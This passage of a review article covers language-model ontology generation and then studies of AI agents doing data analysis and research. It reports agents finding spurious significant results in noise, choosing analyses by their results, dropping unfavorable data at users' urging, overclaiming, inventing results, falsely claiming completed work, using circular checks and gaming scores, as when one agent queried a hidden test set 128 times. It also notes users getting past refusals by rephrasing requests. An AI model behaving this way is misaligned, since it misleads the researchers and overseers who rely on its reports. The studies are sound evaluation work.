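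| Near-duplicate relations | 5.9% | 5.7% | "Has child" and "has children" |
| Relation named after its target class | 24.1% | 8.1% | "Affects company" |

The first two rows show that a consistency check can miss errors in an ontology. A class that is disjoint from its own parent can't have any members, but the ontology remains formally consistent until someone assigns it a member.

These figures count flags that nobody checked by hand. Lisena and colleagues note that some flagged choices are acceptable and that the program marks "corporate acquisition" and "corporate takeover" as possible synonyms. They describe the faults as rare in human work but didn't run the program on any human-made ontology, so the figures don't show that the faults are specific to AI.

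The paper also combines the 19 rates into a harmonic mean of 0.9% for the company reports and 1.5% for the BBC documents. It concludes that the faults affect only a small fraction of each ontology. But a harmonic mean depends mostly on the smallest values. The ordinary means are 4.3% and 3.6%, which makes the company ontology's rate the higher of the two. Neither mean measures the share of elements with at least one flag, which is at least 24% for relations in the company ontology.

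### How well models classify relations

*Large Language Models for Scholarly Ontology Generation* (Aggarwal, Salatino and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 17 models from 2023 and 2024 identify individual relations between topics. The test used 1,000 pairs of topics from the IEEE Thesaurus, an engineering vocabulary, split equally among pairs whose first topic was broader than the second, narrower, the same or unrelated. With a plain prompt, F1 scores ranged from 0.195 (GPT-3.5) to 0.967 (Claude 3 Sonnet). Asking for definitions and reasoning, then repeating the task with the topics swapped, raised one small model's score from 0.552 to 0.906 but lowered Claude 3 Sonnet's to 0.900.

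With the plain prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet made only 33 errors. Fourteen of them were false relations between unrelated topics, which made up a quarter of the test, so the error rate on those pairs was 5.6%. This rate is a serious problem in a real ontology, where almost all pairs are unrelated. The 400 soil carbon concepts form 79,800 pairs. If 1,000 of them are related, the same error rates would produce about 975 correct relations and 4,400 false ones. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest automatically treating topics that rarely appear together in papers as unrelated, which could prevent many of these errors.

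Small models do worse on medical topics without specific training. *Benchmarking Resource-Efficient LLMs for Research Topic Ontology Generation in the Biomedical Field* (Aggarwal, Salatino and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 800 pairs from a medical vocabulary. The best F1 was 66.9% with a plain prompt, 71.6% with an elaborate one, and 91.6% after training on 2,800 similar pairs.

### Tests an ontology can fail

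Ontology engineers often write competency questions, which the finished ontology must be able to answer. A question for soil carbon might be "Which practices raise soil carbon but lower yields?" An ontology that allows only one outcome for each practice couldn't answer this. Whoever writes the questions shouldn't have seen the ontology, because questions derived from its categories would make the test circular.

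Agreement between independent classifiers tests the category definitions. Two people sort, say, 200 new concepts without consulting each other, and Cohen's kappa corrects their agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Suppose both people put 60% of the concepts in one category and spread the rest evenly over the other six. They would agree 39% of the time by chance, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.67. A low kappa shows that the definitions don't determine where concepts belong. But even sorting concepts by their first letter would give a kappa close to 1, so a high value shows only that people can apply the definitions consistently.

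The ontology should also fit concepts from papers published after it was built, without new categories. Vague categories make this test too easy, since almost anything fits under "abstract entity". The classifier needs testing on new material as well. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generating Research Topic Ontologies* (2025), the best F1 on biomedical pairs was 0.917 after training on biomedicine but only 0.782 after training on engineering.

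A final test is whether the ontology improves a later task, such as search. Searches that use the ontology should find more relevant papers than keyword searches, and more than searches that use the same hierarchy with its concept names shuffled.

### Drafts and search aids

Human-made vocabularies have faults too. PhySH, a physics vocabulary, lists "algebraic structure" as an alternative label for "abstract algebra". For *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generating Research Topic Ontologies*, three experts reviewed 608 of PhySH's alternative labels and accepted only 125 as synonyms. Loose labels can still help readers find papers, and for that purpose their usefulness matters more than whether they are strictly correct.

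Much of what language models produce can meet this standard. A survey of 45 ontologies of research fields, cited in Aggarwal and colleagues' biomedical paper, found that people curate 82% of them by hand. Computing's main classification was last updated in 2012. A generated draft is worthwhile if experts can correct it faster than they could write their own, even if many of its relations are wrong. In their engineering study, Aggarwal and colleagues recommend having models write the draft and experts correct it.

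Jiang similarly recommends using judges for fast screening and checking their judgments against later outcomes. Sternlicht and colleagues' results support a coarse screen, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89 when separating highly rated papers from ideas written in one pass, but they don't show that it can rank two good ideas. Users can test such a screen by having people rate the accepted ideas and a random sample of the rejected ones, without knowing which are which. If the two groups get similar ratings, picking ideas at random would have worked just as well.

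## What do agents report when the data are noise or allow many answers?

Researchers can test whether an agent's findings depend on its data by giving it data with no real patterns. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski simulated 100 people with five demographic characteristics and six behaviors, all random noise. He asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whether there were any interesting patterns. Within minutes it reported that people with more education had fewer leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less. The agent also drew a graph and suggested that a slight rise in leisure activities among postgraduates might reflect flexible working hours.

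Kucharski then asked whether the analysis was robust, since the agent had made many comparisons. The agent replied that it had run about 25 tests and that no result remained statistically significant after correcting for that number.

In a fresh session with the same data, the agent instead found that women reported 12.4 leisure activities a month and men 5.8 (p = 0.0001). The link between screen time and physical activity also appeared to reverse with age and to vary by occupation. The agent offered an explanation for each finding, suggesting, for example, that heavy screen use among the over-70s might be a sign of general engagement.

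This was one dataset and two sessions, so it can't show how often agents do this, and a request for interesting patterns invites a search. The gender result is also odd, because 11 variables form 55 pairs, and 55 tests should produce a p-value of 0.0001 in only about one noise dataset in 180. Perhaps the sample was a fluke, the test was a poor fit for the data, or the agent had compared much more than pairs. The correction that the first session offered would not have removed this result, the second session's strongest finding, since correcting for 25 tests would have raised the p-value only to 0.0025.

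### Multiple testing

If every test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one among *n* independent tests on noise is

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

The chance of at least one false positive is 64% for twenty tests, as given earlier, and 94% for 55. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. It turned Kucharski's 0.019 into 0.475. The correction works only if the analyst knows how many tests there were and reports the number honestly.

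Picking the best of several scores also makes chance variation look like an improvement. In InnovationEval (Owen, 2026), agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best. If twenty runs differ only by chance, the best will on average score 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, even though its method is no better.

### One test, chosen after seeing the data

An analyst can also go wrong with a single test. Suppose she wants to know whether a higher minimum wage changed employment. She plots the figures for teenagers and adults, sees a larger change among teenagers, and tests only them. Her report contains one test, so no correction for multiple tests seems necessary. But she would have tested the adults if their figures had changed more. If the data are pure noise and the two groups are independent, her false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%, instead of 5%. The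 statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described this analytic flexibility in 2013 as a "garden of forking paths", and it can occur without any intention to deceive.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested what current agents report when there is no real effect to find. They simulated 100 trials of an employment program that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes recorded at 6 and 12 months. They asked the agent for a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a further study and let it explore the data freely. They also told it to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

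The table shows how often three of the four agents reported a significant effect. The third column gives the number of independent tests an analyst would have to run, reporting only the best result, to report a significant effect as often as the agent did. The last column gives the highest probability that a reader who started at 50% could assign to the effect being real after learning only that the agent had found a significant one.

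| Analyst | Significant results on noise | Equivalent number of tests | Highest belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test fixed in advance | 5% | 1 | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 15 | 65% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 41 | 53% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 76 | 51% |

Testing all 18 outcomes and choosing the best would give a significant result about 60% of the time if the outcomes were independent, and less often if they were related. GPT-6-Luna must therefore have searched further, through subgroups or alternative models. It did much the same with real data from three published economics studies, in which Gunsilius and colleagues either shuffled who received the treatment or invented a treatment that nobody received. The agent reported a significant effect in 97% of 102 such datasets.

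The agents' code was sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran GPT-6-Luna's chosen analyses on fresh simulated data with no effect, the analyses gave false positives 4.1–5.9% of the time, about what a valid test should give. The fault was in the agent's choice of analysis, so rerunning the code would not have exposed it.

Agents differ in how strongly they select analyses by their results. With data from a minimum-wage study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept choosing the same analysis regardless of the result, while GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its analysis when the result looked favorable. An agent's own account of its restraint is unreliable. In a study of immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

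Agents also corrected for multiple tests without being asked, but this didn't solve the problem. If an agent looks through charts of twenty subgroups, tests the five most promising and corrects for five tests, the correction is too weak because it doesn't account for the fifteen subgroups the agent ruled out by eye.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that exploits something no human analyst offers: an agent can repeat its work with no memory of the first attempt. They draw many small random subsets of the data and apply the agent's chosen analysis to each. They sort the subsets into those where the p-value is at least as low as the original and those where it is higher. Then they rerun the agent from the start on subsets of both kinds and count how often it picks the same analysis. If *p* is the original p-value, and *a*₁ and *a*₀ are the shares of favorable and unfavorable subsets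 on which the agent chooses that analysis again, then

$$\text{corrected } p = \frac{p\,a_1}{p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0}$$

In the simulated trials, GPT-6-Luna chose its analysis again on 10.1% of favorable subsets and 0.31% of unfavorable ones. Adjusting for this difference raises a p-value of 0.01 to 0.25. An agent that ignored the results would choose its analysis again equally often on both kinds of subset, so its p-value would not change. The adjustment reduced the share of false positives from 98% to 5.1%.

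The correction requires 640 reruns for each analysis and makes the test less sensitive. When the program really did raise employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test fixed in advance detected the effect 79% of the time, while the corrected test with 240 reruns detected it 49% of the time. The method also assumes that the person wrote the prompt without looking at the data, so it can't correct for a user who reads the first answer and asks again.

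### Pressing for an answer

All these agents were free to choose what to test. Other researchers have fixed the hypothesis and varied the instructions. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, asked agents three questions, each with its own dataset:

- whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin
- whether AI assistance makes programmers slower
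- whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology

They also specified the quantity to estimate so that the answers would be comparable. Two Claude models from Anthropic and two Qwen models from Alibaba each worked under five "personas", or sets of instructions. One of these models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also audited every run for invented results and invalid methods, and passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs.

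Even among the runs that passed, estimates for the television question ranged from negative to positive. The agents made different choices about which other variables to include, how to calculate uncertainty and whether to combine election years. Changing the model while keeping the persona also shifted the conclusions, especially on red cards and programming.

Personas changed the results more when they told the agent how to search than when they told it what to expect. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference. The most extreme persona told the agent to maximize the evidence for the hypothesis by any means and to hide this instruction from its report. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with this persona than with the skeptical one, by 34 percentage points on television news and 66 on programming.

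That gap mostly measures how closely the agents followed their instructions, which spelled out the dubious methods. More worrying, the runs that passed the audit still leaned toward the answer that the prompt encouraged, even though the audit rejected 57% of runs under the most extreme persona and 23% under the neutral one. The auditor was itself a model under test, so passing means only that a run met that model's standards.

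Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found where such pressure affects agents' analyses. They asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using the same data that 73 human teams had already used to study the question. Each agent did the analysis 20 times under each of three prompts.

| Prompt | Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis | Codex runs that supported it |
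|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| "You believe" the hypothesis | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Pick the defensible results that best fit the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates barely changed between prompts. The share that were negative and significant, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 19% under the neutral prompt to 26% under the last one, a difference that could be due to chance. A neutral run already produced about 53 estimates, around ten of which fitted the hypothesis, so the agent could support the hypothesis without new estimates.

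The way the agent got from estimates to a conclusion changed with the prompt. Under the neutral prompt, half of its conclusions cited a rule it had written beforehand, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Under the last prompt, only two of 20 did. Most of the plans stated no rule, and nearly all of those runs ended in support. Alizadeh and colleagues point out that anyone who compared only the estimates would have concluded that the prompt had almost no effect.

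With 20 runs per prompt, the small rises in the second row could be chance or a real but modest effect. But both experiments suggest that a user's stated belief matters much less than a request to select, and that giving agents a fixed hypothesis helps. Under neutral prompts, Claude Code and Codex supported the immigration hypothesis in 10–15% of runs, whereas agents that could choose their own finding reported one in most noise datasets. This comparison is rough because the models and data differed.

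*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps staff at Meta interpret product experiments. Some users asked it whether any seven-day period was significant, or asked for a valid reason to remove a date that was preventing significance. In some sessions the agent itself recommended such steps, including dropping days with unfavorable readings. The paper does not report how often this happened, so it may be rare. But it shows that reliable arithmetic is not enough to prevent the problem, because in Meta's system ordinary code computes every reported figure and the model only chooses which procedures to run.

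Agents sometimes refuse when a user explicitly asks them to search for a significant result. *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?*, by Asher and colleagues, found that users can get past these refusals by reframing the request, according to Daley and colleagues. Someone at Meta used the same kind of reframing when they asked for valid reasons to remove a date.

### When both answers are right

Agents can disagree even without noise or pressure if the question can be read in more than one way. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data on a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. Each agent tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed. 90 agents found that trading volume grew by about 6% a year, and 60 found that it fell by about 5%. The first group measured volume in dollars and the second in shares, and the agents within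 each group agreed almost perfectly. Both answers were correct, because the fund's price rose enough over the period for dollar volume to grow while share volume fell.

Some of the agents' choices of method depended on the underlying model. To measure market efficiency, 87 of 100 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 tested whether one price change predicts the next. All 50 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 used the variance ratio, which compares price swings over longer and shorter intervals. A researcher who runs only one model, even 50 times, could mistake its default method for a consensus.

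Gao and Xiao then gave every agent two reviews by AI reviewers and let it revise. After that, they showed all the agents the five reports that the AI reviewers had rated highest and let them revise again. The table gives the interquartile range of the estimates, in percentage points a year.

| What changed over time? | Working alone | After AI peer review | After seeing the top five reports |
|---|---|---|---|
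| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted spread (gap between the best buying and selling prices) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realized spread (the part of the gap that dealers keep) | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility within the day | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact of trades | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

Peer review left the spread of estimates almost unchanged, although 44% of them moved by more than half a point. Each agent had received different criticism, and the estimates moved in different directions. Seeing the top reports narrowed the spread on three questions and widened it on two. On market efficiency, many agents copied the variance ratio from the top reports but disagreed about whether to keep its sign, which created a new split.

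Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents' final estimates were more alike than their first ones but no more correct. On price impact, four of the five top reports used the same measure, and 58 of the 60 agents that had used a rival measure switched to it. The two measures capture different things, and neither is wrong. On volume, the top reports were divided, and agents switched in both directions. Of the 90 agents that had measured volume in dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Because AI reviewers had picked the top reports, the agents may also have converged on what the reviewers preferred.

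The agents' agreement on price impact is weak evidence that it is the right measure, because they would have agreed just as closely if the top reports had favored a worse one. A reader who saw only the last column could mistake the agreement for strong evidence.

### The cost of an analysis

When an analysis took weeks, a researcher had a reason to ask first whether any result could change her mind. She also had to learn the method well enough to carry it out, and might discover in the process that it didn't suit her question. Gao and Xiao paid a median of about $3 per agent for the first round. At that price, almost any test seems worth running, even one that would give the same number whatever the truth. Daley and colleagues similarly argue that analysts' time no longer limits the search for a favorable result in Meta's experiments, as it once did.

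However, the effort that analysis used to require discouraged useful checks as well as useless tests. A researcher who had spent weeks getting the result she wanted had little desire to run a second analysis that might overturn it. Studies comparing many analysts were rare for the same reason. In the original red-card study, 20 of 29 human teams found significant bias and nine did not, but anyone who read only one team's paper would have missed the disagreement. By one estimate, a comparable project in finance took 164 teams about 27 person-years, while Gao and Xiao's first 150 analyses cost $634 in total.

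Agents also make it easy for a researcher to run every defensible analysis and publish all the results, a practice known as multiverse analysis. In the simulated employment trials, a report on all 18 outcomes would contain about one false positive on average. Readers would know to discount a single p-value of 0.03 if they saw it alongside the other 17, but not if they saw it alone. Bertran and colleagues also used agents to test a published result. They gave the agents the written method of one human team from the red-card study and let them choose the details it left out. The new estimates clustered around the team's own, so those details had mattered little.

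If 70% of the analyses in a multiverse support a claim, the claim isn't 70% likely to be true, because the figure depends on which models and prompts the researcher used, and all the analyses may share a flaw in the data. Agents may also try too narrow a range of methods. None of Gao and Xiao's 150 agents measured change from one period to the next as a ratio, though 58% of the human teams in the finance project did. Claude Code drew opposite conclusions from much the same spread of estimates, so readers need both the full set of estimates and a decision rule set before the results were known.

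Agents make it easy to run many analyses, but that doesn't make researchers publish the full range of results. Asking Meta's agent for every seven-day period would have been as easy as asking for a significant one. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their exact prompts along with the code, which would at least reveal any request to select results. Gao and Xiao also warn developers who might train models to give more consistent answers. If 150 agents all measured volume in dollars, they would report growth of 6% a year with little disagreement, and readers would not learn that the number of shares traded had fallen.

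## How often do agents' papers claim more than their work supports, and why?

The noise experiments mostly tested one decision, which result to report, but a finished paper involves many more. Two groups of researchers have audited large sets of agent-written papers along with their code and logs, and both found that most of the papers claimed more than the work supported.

Fei and colleagues ran the larger audit, AutoResearchEval. For 70 of its 100 tasks, they took a published paper, told the agent what the field had believed and what remained puzzling, and withheld the paper's findings. In the other 30, the agent had to improve a score. Experts sorted the faults they saw in complete runs into 45 patterns, and an AI judge then searched all 800 runs for them. The table shows the six most common patterns and, for comparison, the pattern of inventing results.

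| Fault | Share of 800 runs | Lowest and highest of the eight systems |
|---|---|---|
| Found a serious flaw in self-review but left it uncorrected | 82.5% | 60–92% |
| Overclaimed and concealed negative results | 78.1% | 69–88% |
| Drew a conclusion that the method doesn't support | 77.5% | 72–81% |
| Described a method that the code doesn't implement | 72.1% | 54–87% |
| Relied on circular validation or a shortcut | 69.0% | 64–74% |
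| Substituted a metric that misses the real objective | 68.1% | 64–74% |
| Invented results | 15.6% | 3–36% |

In one run, an agent found a flaw in its result and still published the claim. It was forecasting the energy load of heating and cooling systems, and it reported that a simple model had 22.4% less error than a neural network. The arithmetic was right, but the network had barely learned anything. It explained under 8% of the variance, where the agent had expected more than 60%, so almost any working model would have beaten the network. The agent called the finding "uninterpretable" in its review section but still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure. Retraining the network or adding a simple baseline would have taken about one line of code.

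Agents often overclaim from correct numbers too. Another agent announced a "9.8× improvement" in an object detector. The detector's accuracy score had risen from 0.015 to 0.15, but a usable detector needs well over 0.5. A third agent tuned six parameters until its model matched the known decomposition temperatures of four compounds to within about 0.1 degrees, then presented the match as evidence for a chemical mechanism. A model with six adjustable parameters can match four numbers closely whether or not the mechanism is real.

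Crashes and other engineering faults made up only 7.9% of the 12,712 faults the judge recorded, but about a quarter of runs had an execution fault, and a quarter delivered broken or missing files. The 7.9% figure depends on how finely the taxonomy divides each kind of fault, and only seven of its 45 patterns concern engineering.

### How far to trust the counts

The company Prentis AI produced AutoResearchEval with a coauthor at Stanford. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did the counting as a judge that could open each run's files and rerun its code. Three experts labeled 50 runs to check the judge, and its agreement with them on individual patterns had a Cohen's kappa of 0.75. A model that read only the transcript, in a single pass, had a kappa of 0.53.

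The experts had refined the pattern definitions on the same 50 runs over five rounds, so agreement on new runs might be lower. If the published accuracy figures pool every combination of run and pattern, they imply that the experts found about 11 patterns per run in this sample. The judge's final counts average 16 per run. The sample was meant to represent all 800 runs, so the judge may have been harsher in the full audit than the experts would have been.

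An automatic checker also imposed a quota. It normally rejected any write-up with fewer than 28 numbered issues, and a rejected write-up had to come back with at least five more. So even a flawless run would have received a long list of complaints. The quota pushes the rates in the table upward but doesn't determine them, because an issue could match none of the 45 patterns.

Two of the rates depend partly on how Fei and colleagues set up the tasks. The judge sometimes decided that an agent had substituted a metric by comparing the agent's metric with the one in the withheld paper. In a task about small firms adopting digital technology, the paper measured prediction error, while the agent measured the gap in adoption between firms of different sizes. The task didn't say which quantity the paper had used. Some agents found their source paper through a web search, but the others could only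 guess, so some of the 68.1% may be reasonable choices where the task didn't specify a metric.

The 82.5% figure has a similar problem. The published prompt tells the agent to reread its report as a skeptical reviewer and append a section naming the weakest point, but doesn't tell it to revise the report afterward. Every agent that followed these instructions wrote down a flaw, and the judge's rules count a flaw that is named but not corrected as a fault. The agents are still partly to blame, because the same prompt tells them to "hedge honestly if the evidence is weak" in their conclusion.

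A low rate of leaving known flaws uncorrected isn't necessarily good, because flaws the agent overlooks don't count toward it. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest rate, at 60%, but the highest rates of overclaiming (88%) and of omitting critical limitations (79%).

The taxonomy raises the same questions about agents: whether a measure fits its name, whether the set-up produced the result, and whether the conclusion follows. The individual cases are more reliable than the percentages because readers can check them, for example by comparing the forecasting agent's abstract with its own review.

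### Fifteen open problems

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided hidden targets by telling the agents the rules in advance. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. They also specified what a successful follow-up would have to show. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, the scientist's conditions, and rules of conduct, including a requirement that every number in the paper trace to a log.

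Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, with no time limit. The researchers restarted an agent up to five times if it stopped before judging its paper complete. None of the 135 papers met every condition. To pass either the completeness check or the integrity check, a paper had to satisfy every item on it. Only one paper passed the completeness check, which covers everything the agent had to deliver, and 114 failed the integrity check.

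| Agent's model | Papers passing integrity, of 15 | Integrity items passed | Papers with numbers that contradict the evidence | Papers with false claims of completed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 12 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 13 | 9 |
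| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 14 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 14 | 12 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 54% | 11 | 11 |

The top three agents would stand apart from the rest even without the all-or-nothing rule. If passing 90% of the items were enough, GPT-6 Astra would pass on 13 papers and the next two agents on nine each, but the other six would still pass on none. With only 15 papers per agent, chance could easily explain the gap between 11 and 6, but not the gap between 11 and zero.

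GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it graded its own papers. It passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on slightly more items than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so it wasn't simply partial to OpenAI's models, but it could still have favored its own work. The expert check doesn't settle this. Scientists read papers by three other agents and commented on the papers' success, weaknesses and quality. The judge agreed with all 41 of their criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its aim, but so would a judge that failed every paper. The researchers also didn't ask the scientists directly whether a paper reported its work truthfully, which is what the integrity score measures.

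Most integrity failures were false or contradictory statements about the work, and some involved misattributed numbers. The text didn't match the code in 90 papers, the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and the agent claimed work it hadn't done in 68. Only 21 papers had misleading comparisons or conclusions, the category closest to spurious rigor.

Lee and colleagues also read the logs of 64 runs. In 58 of them, the agent had accepted a weak check as proof that its work was complete. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program that checked for missing runs against this faulty schedule instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never taken place. This validation was circular, because a check against the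 schedule could not detect runs the agent had forgotten to schedule.

### When the overclaim is a negative result

A smaller study seems at first to contradict both audits. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers, a design the study calls a shadow evaluation. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

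The agents did almost all the engineering without help. Kirgis and colleagues trace the rejections to five other failures:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires.
- They responded to problems in the research design with small changes, not new ideas.
- They didn't abandon approaches that had failed.
- They managed time and money poorly, leaving more than half of the $3,000 unspent.
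- They lost track of instructions, including the page limit.

But the logs contained no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper more convincing. The agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the tests failed. Seven of the 11 collaborators who predicted the outcome had expected the agents to cherry-pick or search for statistically significant results. In AutoResearchEval, the same model had overclaimed and concealed negative results in 86 of 100 runs.

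The instructions explain part of the difference. Kirgis and colleagues told the main agent to double-check its helper agents' work, and it caught all five cases in which a helper had invented or misrepresented a result. The agents also went through about 15 rounds of review. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and they responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

Even so, one of the two papers overclaimed a negative result. The task was to build a detector that warns when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. The agent tried six statistics drawn from the model's internal workings. None helped, and the agent argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, a co-author of the original study, called this "a huge leap". The same objection appeared in the agent's own last review, but the agent submitted the paper anyway, with two hours and 59%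 of its model-use budget remaining.

Kirgis and colleagues counted deception as reward hacking only when it supported a marketable claim, so they didn't count this paper. Two papers are too few to estimate a rate, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The researchers disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which could have affected how they read the logs. A rerun of the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had most of the same failures and also ended in an openly reported negative result.

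### Why agents overclaim

Lack of time is a poor explanation for overclaiming. The agents in *Into the Unknown* had no deadline, those in the shadow evaluation left money unspent, and Lee and colleagues found no sign that an agent's longer runs produced better papers than its shorter ones. Four other explanations are more plausible, but few experiments have tested them directly.

One reason agents' papers claim too much is that agents pursue a number because it raises their score. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two older systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four pitfalls: choosing easy benchmarks, training on test data, misusing metrics, and selecting results after seeing them. The researchers invented a puzzle about strings of colored shapes so that the systems couldn't have seen it in training.

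When The AI Scientist v2 was shown the best previous score on each benchmark, the share of its choices that were the easiest benchmarks rose from 18% to 47%. Agent Laboratory usually chose the first four benchmarks on the list, whatever they were. Neither system trained on the test data, and their choice of metrics looked arbitrary rather than intended to improve their results. But both sometimes replaced the supplied data with a subset of it or with data they had generated, and some of the resulting papers didn't mention the change.

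The clearest evidence concerned the built-in step that both systems used to choose which experiment to write up. Luo and colleagues gave this step five experiments ranked from best to worst on training, validation and test results, then reversed the order of the test results and left everything else unchanged. The step favored experiments with strong test scores even when their training and validation results were weak. This behavior, which came from the software's design, is like running many analyses and publishing the luckiest one.

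Current agents also game their scores when they can. In one AutoResearchEval task, an agent queried the scoring service 128 times and kept the settings that did best on the hidden test data. In another, the agent was supposed to learn to solve an equation from examples, but it found the exact solution in the task's documentation and submitted the formula without reading the training data.

But trying to improve a score can't explain most of the overclaiming. The judge found overclaiming in 625 of the 800 runs, and only 240 runs had a score to improve. At least 385 of the 560 open-ended runs (69%) must therefore have overclaimed, even if all 240 scored runs did too.

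A second explanation is that agents don't have to change a report when their own review finds a problem. Fei and colleagues favor this explanation, and it fits the forecasting agent well. They suggest that the software could refuse a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim, but they didn't test this. The shadow evaluation comes closest to a test. Repeated reviews there made the claims more modest but didn't improve the research, and one unsupported conclusion survived. Restarting the agents in *Into the Unknown* did little for integrity, perhaps because each agent decided for itself whether its work was finished. This explanation covers only the flaws that agents notice, and the final review missed a critical flaw in 63% of AutoResearchEval runs.

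Fei and colleagues argue that the underlying deficit is in the models, because all eight systems had the same faults. Their design can't establish this. Six of the models ran in Claude Code and the other two each ran in their own software, so no model ran in more than one program. The systems also received the same instructions, which could have caused the faults they shared.

Training is a third possible cause. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and a rater who sees only a finished report may prefer a confident one. None of these studies changed how a model was trained, so the evidence is indirect. The most useful comparison is between Claude models that did the same 15 tasks with the same software in *Into the Unknown*.

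| Model | Scientists' conditions met | Integrity items passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 71% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 90% |

The first three models became better at the research but hardly more truthful about it. Then the integrity score rose by 24 points in Claude Opus 5.5. If truthful reporting followed from ability, the two scores should have risen together. The jump suggests that something specific in how Anthropic developed that model improved its reporting, though the study can't show what it was.

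The fourth explanation is that agents imitate published papers, which mostly report successes. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have older models produce a machine learning paper almost unaided. Three failed, and a conference for AI-written work accepted the fourth. The models tended to declare success despite obvious failures, and the accepted paper needed editing with human help to tone down its claims.

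Trehan and Chopra cite two mathematicians who found GPT-5 Pro overconfident in existing methods, but weren't surprised, because published mathematics rarely discusses why an obvious approach fails. Imitation of training data is easier to demonstrate in code, where the models kept installing outdated versions of software libraries that were common in that data, even when told to use newer ones. No one has tested whether the same habit makes a model overstate its findings. The fourth paper and the papers in the shadow evaluation reported negative results, so agents can evidently depart from the usual report of success.

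The request itself is the best-tested influence on how much agents claim. The experiments on immigration and social policy showed that changing a prompt can change an agent's conclusion while its estimates stay much the same. AutoResearchEval asked every agent for a one-sentence finding "that resolves the open question", and the shadow evaluation required a paper and gave the agents no way to decline. An agent whose work settles nothing can satisfy the wording of such a request only by claiming too much. Researchers could run a simple test of this by repeating the same tasks with "the evidence does not settle the question" as an accepted answer.

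### Whether stronger models overclaim less

AutoResearchEval suggests that better models won't solve overclaiming. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the strongest models tested, had the fewest faults overall (1,396, against 1,818 for the worst system) and almost never invented results, but it overclaimed more often than six of the other seven systems. *Into the Unknown* suggests the opposite, since its pass rates on integrity range from zero to 11 of 15.

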